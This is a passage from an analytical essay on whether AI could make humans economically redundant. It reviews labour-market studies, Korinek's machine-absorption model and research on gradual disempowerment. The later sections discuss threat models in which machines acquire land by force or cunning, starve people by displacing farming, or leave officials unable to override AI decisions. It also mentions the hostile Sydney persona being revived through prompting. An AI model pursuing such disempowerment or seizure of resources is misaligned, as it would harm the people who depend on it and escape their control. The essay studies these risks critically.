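Liability can have a similar effect. A hospital might keep a radiologist to check a machine's readings because it wants a qualified person to answer for a missed tumour. However, a patient can sue the hospital itself, which can pay damages from its own funds or insurance without employing a radiologist. If machines came to make fewer mistakes than doctors, insurers would have reason to charge more to cover a doctor's readings than a machine's.

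Rules of this kind also protect fewer jobs than they seem to. If the law requires a radiologist to sign every scan, a hospital with good machines might ask a radiologist who now reads 50 scans a day to sign 5,000 (both figures are invented). The hospital could then obey the law with a hundredth of the radiologists, but they would not really be checking the scans.

Programming gives some idea of how this happens, although its rules come from employers and custom rather than the law. On many software projects, a second person reviews each code change before it is accepted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined reviews at 224 organisations that publish AI code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Human reviewers looked at about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points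 lower, though this gap vanished after weighting by contributor. Among the heaviest users of automation, called "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent.

Part of that difference predates the tools, since the same fleet operators got reviews on only about half of their changes in early 2024. Even so, their review rate fell sharply in two years, without anyone having to abolish a rule.

A government could also repeal a legal requirement, perhaps because a neighbouring country had done so and its hospitals were cheaper. Workers would need enough political influence to stop the repeal. Legal requirements are therefore a weak answer to the redundancy argument, which holds that people lose that influence when nobody needs them.

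### Employment and hiring so far

Few people have needed any of these protections yet. Employment figures can show whether firms are replacing people now, and which people, but they are a poor test of full redundancy because they can't show whether machines will take the last few essential jobs, which matter most in the weak-link models. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth rates for the next 75 years are indistinguishable whether the economy will always need people or will eventually stop needing them.

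The best-known evidence of replacement comes from a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace.

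About half of the gap comes from growth in other jobs, so it does not mean AI has destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs. Still, the gap has widened from 15 per cent a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

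Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education and is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

Studies from elsewhere disagree. In France, hiring of 21-to-29-year-olds on permanent contracts has dropped by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026). But Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found, in *Generative AI*, that fewer contracts were ending and that firms using AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

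Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment among Germans aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell 14 per cent, from about 279,000 to 239,000. The ifo Institute, which published the figure in November, warned that demographic change and longer training might explain part of the fall. Among Germans of all ages, employment grew 1.8 per cent in the most exposed occupations and fell 6.4 per cent in the least exposed, the opposite of what mass replacement would produce.

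The same article describes an analysis of all 27 EU member states by Eurofound, an EU agency, that finds no special effect on the young. Their hiring rate fell from 17.9 per cent in 2022 to 15.9 per cent in 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell proportionally slightly more, from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent. In Canada, HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that youth hiring rates fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4 to 3.3 per cent) than in jobs where AI could more easily replace people (from 3.2 to 3 per cent).

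*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the United States in the summer of 2026, whether recent graduates were compared with those of earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes an estate agent is missing from the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed.

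Given these studies, it is fairly likely that firms in some countries are hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. This is far from making people redundant, but it could matter later if beginners never get the experience that now protects senior workers.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

One reason for the small effects is that most American firms still don't use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent did between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey, gives 24.6 per cent for early October and 25 per cent for the start of November. The November figure came after an executive order led the bureau to start asking firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).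 Among firms with 250 or more employees, about 41 per cent use AI.

The survey counts a firm as an AI user whether it has automated its accounts department or used a chatbot to write a slogan. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives more detail for the winter of 2025–26. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

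*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found much wider use of AI, at 69 per cent of firms, but nine in ten executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years. They predicted a 0.7 per cent cut in employment over the next three. However, executives may not notice a job they never advertised. In the PYMNTS survey, small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off.

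### Software and research

Programming is a better place to look for weak links because AI already does so much of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes developers made by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive agents, which work through a task alongside the developer, and 180 per cent with agents that work alone.

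Much less of this reached the public. Developers with the tools started 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more software, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total use. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

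Human review is a likely bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's "2x" mandate, identifies it in the title. But the app figures suggest that people's limited time for using apps is another bottleneck, which faster review would not relieve. A low elasticity of substitution between AI and people today would not prove that people are permanently necessary either, because it reflects current tools and firms can drop the human step, as the fleet operators on GitHub have partly done.

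Research should be harder to automate than programming, because somebody has to decide what is worth doing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to choose which ones to invert.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

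This test was better designed than most, because the agents could not have found the answers online and the graders knew the subject better than anyone. It covered only two papers, though, and used the agents of mid-2026. It is good evidence that research still needed people in July 2026, but we can infer little from it about how long that will last.

### Physical work

Almost none of these figures measure what robots can do. The main exposure scores in the Stanford study rate tasks by how well a language model could handle them, so a roofer counts as safe even if a roofing robot is about to go on sale. This gap is serious because Bara's argument depends on physical work.

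Machines already do much physical work commercially. Industrial robots weld and paint car bodies, and one combine harvester replaces dozens of farm workers. But these machines mostly do one job in surroundings that people have arranged to suit them, while rewiring a house requires varied work in an unfamiliar building.

Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that, task by task, machines have improved faster than workers by at least 3.2 percentage points a year in farming and 5.5 in car-making, compared with 9.5 in the computer industry. They asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half as fast, the machines' advantage falls to 0.7 points in farming and 1.4 in car-making.

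At 3.2 points a year, machines double their productivity relative to workers about every 22 years. That would eventually overcome any finite cost, but it would make no difference to a job that machines cannot do at all.

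## Whether an economy could run without people

The economist Anton Korinek has long argued that if machines learned to do every job, an economy would not need people even to buy what it makes. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he imagines a visitor from another galaxy watching humans and machines interact on Earth. The visitor can't tell whether the humans control the little black boxes they carry around or the boxes control the humans, and probably concludes that two kinds of moderately intelligent entity live here.

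### Korinek's symmetric model

Economists usually treat people as agents, who work and consume, and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek instead treats both as entities that use resources, supply work and multiply. A family uses food and housing, and a data centre uses electricity and new chips. We call the first consumption and the second investment, but both use up part of what the economy produces.

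The model has two main equations:

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X_h + X_m = Y

Y is output, L_h and L_m are the work that humans and machines supply, and A_h and A_m measure how productive that work is. T is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and F is the rule that turns these inputs into output. X_h and X_m are the amounts of output that humans and machines use, and they add up to Y. The equations allow X_h to be zero.

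Each population grows when its members absorb more than they need to maintain themselves, and shrinks when they absorb less. Thomas Malthus described human populations this way in 1798, and Korinek applies the same rule to machines.

He works through the simplest case, in which machine work can replace human work unit for unit, in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). To put invented numbers into it, imagine an island with 100 plots of land, where

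Y = √(100 × (people + machines))

Each person and each machine does one unit of work. A person needs one unit of output to live and raise a successor. A machine needs a tenth of a unit to keep running and pay for its eventual replacement. The island could sustain any of these populations, among others:

| Who lives on the island | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
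| As many people as possible | 278 | 2,222 | 500 |
| Mostly machines | 100 | 8,000 | 900 |
| Machines alone | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

With 100 people and no machines, the land is already crowded, and one more worker, human or machine, adds only half a unit of output. A machine that used 0.6 units to run would leave less food for people. One that uses 0.1 leaves 0.4 for people, so the first machines allow more people to live on the same land. Each further machine adds less, and after about 2,222 machines, an extra one adds less than it uses. Beyond that point, the land supports fewer people with each added machine, although output keeps rising.

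Korinek calls the set of all these combinations the absorption frontier. The island's place on it depends on who controls the land. When there are as many people as possible, people own everything and the machines get only their upkeep. Korinek notes that we could equally call these machines "emancipated but broke". When there are only machines, they hold all the land and spend the rent on more machines. He concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible.

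This is a claim about possibility, not a forecast. Korinek assumes that machines can do all the work, including building their successors. He suggests they might buy land, because they were more productive or more patient than people, or take it by force or superior cunning. They wouldn't need to be conscious to do so. His example is a computer virus, which already absorbs resources that belong to somebody else.

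### Competition for land and energy

People can starve on the island even if machines own nothing. The example again starts with 100 people, each owning one plot. Half of the output goes to workers as wages and half to landowners as rent, so each person gets half a unit from each source, together just enough to live on. Investors then bring in machines until another one would earn only its upkeep of 0.1. They stop at 2,400 machines, when output has risen from 100 to 500.

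As in Hanson's model, a person's wage falls to the cost of a machine, here from 0.5 to 0.1. Machine operators bid against each other for space, which raises the rent on a plot from 0.5 to 2.5. Someone who kept her plot now gets 2.6 units, more than twice what she needs, while someone who sold hers gets 0.1. She can't rent a plot to grow her own food, because one that feeds a single person rents for 2.5. If all 100 people had sold their land to investors on the mainland, they would all fall below subsistence while the island produced five times as much as before.

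According to Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), land was scarce and labour plentiful for most of history. An extra person produced roughly what he ate, and the lords who controlled the land had the power. After the Industrial Revolution, human labour became the scarce input, which is why living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. AI could make labour plentiful again.

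In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) consider machines that act for themselves because people do not, or cannot, assert ownership over them. Humans' ability to turn food into new people barely improves, while the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. If both trends continue, machines outcompete humans.

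At first the machines would compete mainly for things people have little use for, such as silicon, and humanity as a whole would probably gain from trading with them. Later the competition would spread to land and energy, and prices would rise beyond what ordinary people could pay. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population could then decline without a famine. Couples who felt they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children might have fewer than two. This would be hard to recognise, since birth rates in most rich countries are already below replacement for reasons that have little to do with AI.

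People start out owning the land, but Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons they might sell it to machines. People may be less patient than machines, and machines could earn more from a plot and so offer more for it. They therefore suggest a human "reservation" of land and energy rights that people are not allowed to sell. They also think that a few very enhanced humans could buy other people's land for the same reasons.

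Korinek concluded in 2018 that, as machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep owning everything, so machines never get more than their upkeep. The second is that machines have no use for the land and energy that human goods require. The third is that human work stays essential to something machines need.

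Ownership would not help someone who had already sold her land. The condition about land and energy may be easier to meet than it sounds. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that humans use only a tiny fraction of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that AI might lift one resource limit after another, as we seem to have avoided the limits that scarce fossil fuels might have imposed. New supplies would help only if they grew faster than the number of machines and were available where the machines operated, since a machine that can run in orbit may still be cheaper to run on Earth.

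### Whether production needs human buyers

Many people take the problem of Moravec's full warehouses as proof that an economy without human workers would defeat itself.

Imas makes the strongest case for this objection in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Sales then total only 200 units a day, though the machines could produce 10,000.

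In a numerical version, output depends on spending:

output = basic spending / (1 − share of each extra pound that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90p of each extra pound they receive and owners spend 20p. Before AGI, labour receives 60 per cent of income, so on average people spend 62p of each extra pound. If basic spending, which doesn't depend on income, is 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100. After AGI, labour's share falls to 5 per cent and average spending falls to 23.5p. Cheaper goods raise basic spending slightly, to 40, but output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though technology has improved.

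In this version, the money that owners don't spend drops out of the economy. Normally they would invest it or lend it to somebody who would. When Imas adds investment, it has to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to make that happen, output drops to about 37. That share is high, but China has invested over 40 per cent of its output for about two decades.

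Imas doubts that AGI would shrink the economy, because rich people have always found new things to want and he expects governments to give people money before a collapse goes that far. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, finds that output can also fall for a different reason, in a model where a single firm dominates both its product market and the labour market.

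Even if demand did collapse, the workers would gain no bargaining power. In the fish and coconut story, the economy shrinks but keeps running, and the ten owners still eat their fill, so they have no selfish reason to pay the workers to come back. The demand objection is only about how large an economy might be without human wages.

Korinek calls it a fallacy that only humans can provide demand, and his second equation shows why. If machines absorb everything the economy makes, the amount they absorb (X_m) equals total output (Y), and nothing goes unsold. A mining company that orders a thousand robots creates demand, and so does an owner who has enough consumer goods but wants a private army or a colony on Mars. Demand would run out only if such owners tired of power and status as well as consumer goods.

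Machines can place the orders too. Korinek and Stiglitz observed in 2017 that machines were already trading securities and making payments, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey how AI agents might plan and carry out long tasks across the economy with little human oversight. But a machine can place an order without being the reason for it. An AI agent that restocks a supermarket spends the owner's money on things for human shoppers, and the orders would stop if the shoppers disappeared.

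### A loop with no people in it

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 blog post by Scott Alexander, describes an electric-car battery company that gradually loses its human participants. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, then its workers with robots, then its chief executive with business software. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Finally, the company stops making batteries for family cars and makes them for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change is profitable, but by the end no human wants anything the company does.

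Alexander gives a simple example of an economy that runs without people. One firm turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two firms trade with each other and expand forever, whether or not anybody else wants either product.

He doubts that such a loop would form. The first companies exist to sell things to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of orders should lead back to a person. Every chain of shareholders should also lead back to a person. One of his readers added that billions of consumers are hard to replace, and that even if most became obsolete, the few million who owned the first AIs would still be very rich customers.

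Alexander thought a loop might still start by accident. He cited two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other and raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. This is a good example of machine activity becoming disconnected from what humans want, but it did not cause any factory to expand. Someone could also start a loop on purpose. Alexander suggested that a philanthropist might set up an automated charity to support mathematical research, which would then spend money according to its own preferences. He expected such entities to remain a small part of the economy because their influence would depend on how much money they held.

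This last point is less reassuring over a long period. Suppose the charity holds 0.1 per cent of all wealth, reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 5 per cent. It would own half of everything after about 150 years. This is unlikely, because people would have to leave the charity alone throughout and its wealth would have to keep growing twice as fast as theirs. Still, an economy that people started won't necessarily keep serving them.

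A Marxian version of the objection is that an economy without human workers would make no profit. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, assumes that only human labour creates new value, and that machines pass on the value that went into them. Profit then comes from the gap between the value workers create and the wages they receive. If 100 workers each create £30 of value an hour and earn £20, their employers keep £1,000 an hour. The employers keep £100 if machines replace 90 of the workers, and nothing if machines replace them all. Song concludes that the rate of profit tends to zero unless new kinds of human work appear fast enough to make up for the old ones.

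The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. A robot farm that sows one tonne of grain and harvests three has two tonnes left over, which it can sell or sow. Someone who accepts Song's theory can say that the extra grain has no value in Marx's sense, but the farm can still expand. At most, the argument shows that a fully automated economy would no longer be capitalism as Marx defined it.

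### What machines would have to make for themselves

To keep running, Alexander's two firms also need each robot to produce at least as much steel as it takes to replace it. If a mining robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 30 tonnes before it wears out, each generation of robots can be three times as large as the last. If it produces only 9, each generation is smaller than the last until none are left, whatever the price of steel. Real robots also need motors, batteries and chips. The factories that make these parts need chemicals, clean water and steady power, and all the equipment needs repair.

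AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* suggests that robots would be easy to mass-produce. A humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, so it should cost tens of thousands of dollars if factories make as many robots as cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

That sum leaves out electricity and repairs, and it assumes the robot can already do the job. It also shows only whether a firm would want to buy the robot. To build it themselves, robots would have to make every part. If they could make everything except the chips, the number of new robots would still depend on whoever made the chips.

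Parts of the production chain already run with few people. Driverless trucks carry ore at large mines in Western Australia. The Japanese company Fanuc uses robots to build robots, and automated carriers move silicon wafers around chip plants. But people still maintain this equipment, deal with unexpected breakdowns and build new mines and plants. The most advanced chips also depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers, and teams of engineers install and maintain it.

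Korinek estimates in his lecture that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely cognitive work. AI that can design a power station but not weld a pipe would therefore leave most of the work to people. He adds that automating the rest would then be so valuable that it would attract heavy investment. A machine-run economy's growth rate would depend on how quickly its robots and server farms could double their own number.

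A machine-run economy would not have to copy ours, though. It could do without farms, hospitals and schools. It might accept older, slower chips that are much easier to make, and it could use stockpiles of hard-to-make parts while it learned to produce them. It would still have to learn to make many things, but fewer than people make now.

The answer also depends on how long the economy has to run without people. If everyone stopped working today, most power grids would probably fail within days. A more automated economy might run for years and then stop when the equipment that repaired it wore out, as happens in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops". Only an economy that can replace its own chip plants and power stations can run without people permanently, and nobody has built anything close to that.

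Most people could be redundant even if an economy still needed humans for one essential task. If machines could do everything except maintain lithography equipment, the economy would depend on several thousand engineers, and everyone else would be redundant. The engineers' employers would also have a strong incentive to spend heavily on automating this maintenance.

### The abandoned farms

In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), fleets of privately owned robots do enough mining and manufacturing by 2029 to build more robots, which then do more of both. Critch and Tsimerman assume this rather than argue for it, since they want to show how AI could kill everyone and are not trying to predict dates.

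In another of their scenarios, nobody intends to kill anyone. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, people befriend them, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and they outnumber human voters. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short and human protests fail. Within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

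As on the island with 2,400 machines, an operator could pay more for a plot than a hungry person could. But for nearly everyone to starve, people would have to lose their income from land as well as their wages, and they would have to lose control of governments. Humans own nearly all farmland today, and a farmer who leased her fields for solar panels would have plenty of money for food, so somebody would have a reason to keep growing it. Governments could also protect farmland by law, as many already do.

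The robots in this story have also pledged to give their earnings to charity, and Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why none of that money buys food. They stress that the outcome is avoidable. The scenario is useful mainly because it shows how much has to fail besides wages. Their timetable of three years from the first common humanoid robots to a robot workforce seems far too fast.

The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks the outcome is unavoidable. His dialogue *No People as Pets* originated an argument that people could offer no labour that a machine-run economy would need. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a summary of the dialogue for general readers, gives the steps of the argument.

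Machines and living things need different surroundings. Making chips and metal parts takes heat, pressure and chemicals that would kill people, while the oxygen people need rusts machines. People could therefore survive only behind a barrier, which only the machines would be strong enough to maintain and which they would have to keep perfect for ever. Landry argues that they would do this only in exchange for something, and that people have just three basic things to trade: physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines would do the first two better and have no use for the third, so they would have no reason to maintain the barrier.

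The argument makes a stronger claim than its conclusion requires, since human labour could be worth something to machines and still not earn enough to support a person. But "for ever" and "perfect" are very demanding standards, and a barrier that failed in one place might be repaired before everyone died.

A commenter on the summary found a more basic gap. If people have nothing to trade, machines will look after them only if someone has built the machines to care about them. Whether anyone can do that is the ordinary problem of AI alignment, which Landry's argument about labour doesn't settle. Landry replied that alignment depends on shared physical needs, so the goals of two kinds of being that use different materials and energy must diverge. He gives little reason to believe this. People keep tropical fish alive in water that people can't breathe, and get no work out of them. Most fish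 don't live in aquariums, though, so the example shows only that such care is possible.

People might also have something to offer besides labour. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a legal article, argues that if AIs could own property and make contracts, humans and AIs would both gain far more from trade than from war. A reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi defends a version of the argument that doesn't require AIs to want to hire humans. People could live entirely on income from what they own, and AIs would leave that property alone because seizing it might damage the capital markets they relied on. This is a better answer to Landry than looking for a job that only humans can do, but it protects only people who have property and don't sell it.

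## How losing economic usefulness could cost people political and military power

Income from property lasts only while courts and police enforce the owner's claims, and so far people have staffed both. So the third step of the redundancy argument, that people lose influence once nobody needs them, matters to shareholders as well as to people with nothing to sell.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this step. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without an AI system rebelling or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Economies, cultures and governments would depend on people less and less, and gradually stop serving them.

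People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence without trying, because an economy or army that depends on people has to keep them alive, trained and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this second kind matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want to earn money, and none of them has to care about the customer who drinks it. She can pay because she does useful work too. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. If machines did the work, people would earn and spend less, and their wishes would have less effect on what firms produce.

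People could lose their economic usefulness without any firm wanting that to happen. Firms that employ people must deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster one. A student who expects machines to take over translation has less reason to spend years learning it, which leaves fewer human translators and makes the machines more necessary.

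Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined everybody who adopted it tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. If AI systems came to write, select and even read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing people any good. The nearest thing to an example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Accounts of Sydney went viral and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave similarly.

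Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law as officials and judges. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. They add that South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schools and the rule of law while they were autocracies, and became democracies about two generations later. A state that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used machines as police officers and clerks would face much less of this pressure.

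Losses in one area could then speed up losses in the others. Companies that replace workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with theirs for decades. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. For example, if the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens then depend for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

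Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power without becoming poor. In what they call relative disempowerment, people live well but have very little control. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy, or live under laws too complicated for any of them to understand.

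Some of these links have much better evidence than others. Rulers have clearly relied on people, and rights often grew at the same time, but the timing alone doesn't prove that one caused the other. Oil states offer some evidence about what happens when rulers need less tax. There is little doubt that competition makes firms adopt labour-saving machines, but the claim that it will make them hand over their major decisions is a prediction. The argument about culture rests mainly on an analogy with evolution.

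The tobacco example gives evidence for both sides, because many countries eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's money. Nobody has yet measured a loop in which the economy, culture and the state each push the others away from human interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the complexity of legislation and the share of large corporate decisions that AI systems make.

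### Newer accounts of how it could happen

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, adds an intermediate stage in which people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. An editor who accepts most of an assistant's suggestions may publish articles that no longer reflect her own judgement. If she also publishes twice as many, other editors will have to work the same way. The study separates this kind of disempowerment, which affects one person in one situation, from the permanent and structural kind, and evidence that the first is happening would not prove that the second is.

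*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain of causes inside government. AI systems direct resources to whatever attracts the most outrage, which makes human deliberation look slow and expensive. Institutions therefore delegate more to AI, and officials get out of practice until nobody can challenge the machines' decisions and the change becomes irreversible.

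Each of the five links in this chain is plausible, but all five must hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time. The links probably aren't independent, since officials who are out of practice have more reason to delegate. For the same reason, a government that kept its officials in practice could weaken several links at once.

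### Living on AI as other states live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on money, comparing a government funded by AI revenue with one funded by oil. Political scientists call oil-funded countries rentier states because they collect rent from a resource and need little from their own taxpayers. Such countries often end up with worse government and poorer citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

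According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. If a year of schooling costs £8,000 and raises the tax a pupil will pay over her lifetime by £12,000 (both figures are invented), even a selfish finance minister would pay for the school. But if machines will do all the work, the extra tax is zero, so he would save £8,000 by closing the school and would keep it open only if somebody could force him to.

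AI resembles oil in that it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states control it, and it can produce revenue without most citizens' help. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold if other governments' sources of revenue start to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

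They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it would remove two limits on that effect. A petrostate still needs people to pump the oil, run the ministries and serve in the army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out.

Drago and Laine's own evidence complicates their argument. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 per person, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threats rulers face, because a ruler who fears a revolt provides hospitals and schools to placate people.

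So two governments that depended equally on oil treated their people very differently. The Omanis' ability to cause trouble, rather than the tax they paid, seems to have protected them. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can later withdraw this kind of bargain, and that surveillance and autonomous drones would make revolts much easier to prevent. Their argument then depends more on force than on taxes.

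*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same comparison to a proposed tax on the use of AI. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Its advice to pass the tax early, while governments still have reasons to care about citizens, seems sensible. But a government that came to depend on a token tax for its revenue would be the kind of rentier state that Drago and Laine worry about.

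### What oil has done to governments

In *What have we learned about the resource curse?*, Ross (2014) reviewed the hundreds of studies published since 2001 and found robust evidence that oil tends to make authoritarian regimes last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. These findings are narrower than the popular version of the resource curse, because they concern petroleum rather than all minerals, and evidence that oil prolongs authoritarian rule doesn't imply that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

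Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Most earlier studies had compared countries with one another. Saudi Arabia has more oil than Denmark and less democracy, but the reason could also be its different history or neighbours. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time. They found no association between a country coming to depend more on oil and its becoming less democratic, or democratising less than it otherwise would have.

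Andersen and Ross disputed the published version of this work, which uses data from 1800 to 2006, arguing that the effect of oil changed during that period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit, so rulers got relatively little revenue from oil. Many governments then nationalised their oil. The link between oil and lasting autocracy appears after that, so an average over two centuries can hide it.

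If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money matters as much as the amount. A government would still depend on its taxpayers if AI profits stayed with private companies, although it might also come to depend on those companies.

A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018), reported that most published studies are consistent with a resource curse but that researchers disagree considerably about how it works. This complicates the comparison with AI, which depends on one particular mechanism. Oil might keep dictators in power by letting them ignore taxpayers, but it might also do so by paying for more secret police.

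Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most successful democracies. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, warns against treating it as a model for everyone. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials, little corruption and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

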